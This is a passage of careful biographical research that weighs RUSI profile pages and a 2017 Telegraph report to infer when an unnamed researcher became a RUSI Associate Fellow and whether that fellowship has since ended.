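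It is unclear when she left the staff and became an Associate Fellow. In her profile, RUSI calls her an Associate Fellow and lists the Military Sciences job as her most recent post, but does not mention the senior research fellowship that the Telegraph reported in 2017. The newspaper may have got her title wrong. But RUSI also describes her as responsible for research, articles and events on her subjects, which sounds more like a staff job than an outside affiliation. The most likely explanation is that RUSI wrote the profile while she was a senior research fellow and later changed only her title. In that case, she became an Associate Fellow after April 2017.

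The fellowship has probably ended. In another version of the profile, RUSI describes her as "previously" an Associate Fellow. She is still listed as an Associate Fellow on an older RUSI page for the Military Sciences group, which dates from about 2024, since it advertises a conference for NATO's 75th anniversary. If RUSI kept that list up to date, she remained a fellow until at least about then. She is missing from a later RUSI list, on which two former members of staff, Paul O'Neill and Juliana Suess, have become fellows. Her name still appears in RUSI's *Technology, Security and Intelligence*, but without a title, although the people listed around her have titles.

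Her employer since she left the RUSI staff is unknown, and neither version of her RUSI profile names one. Other people share her name, so it would be unsafe to attribute a later job or publication to her without some connection to RUSI.
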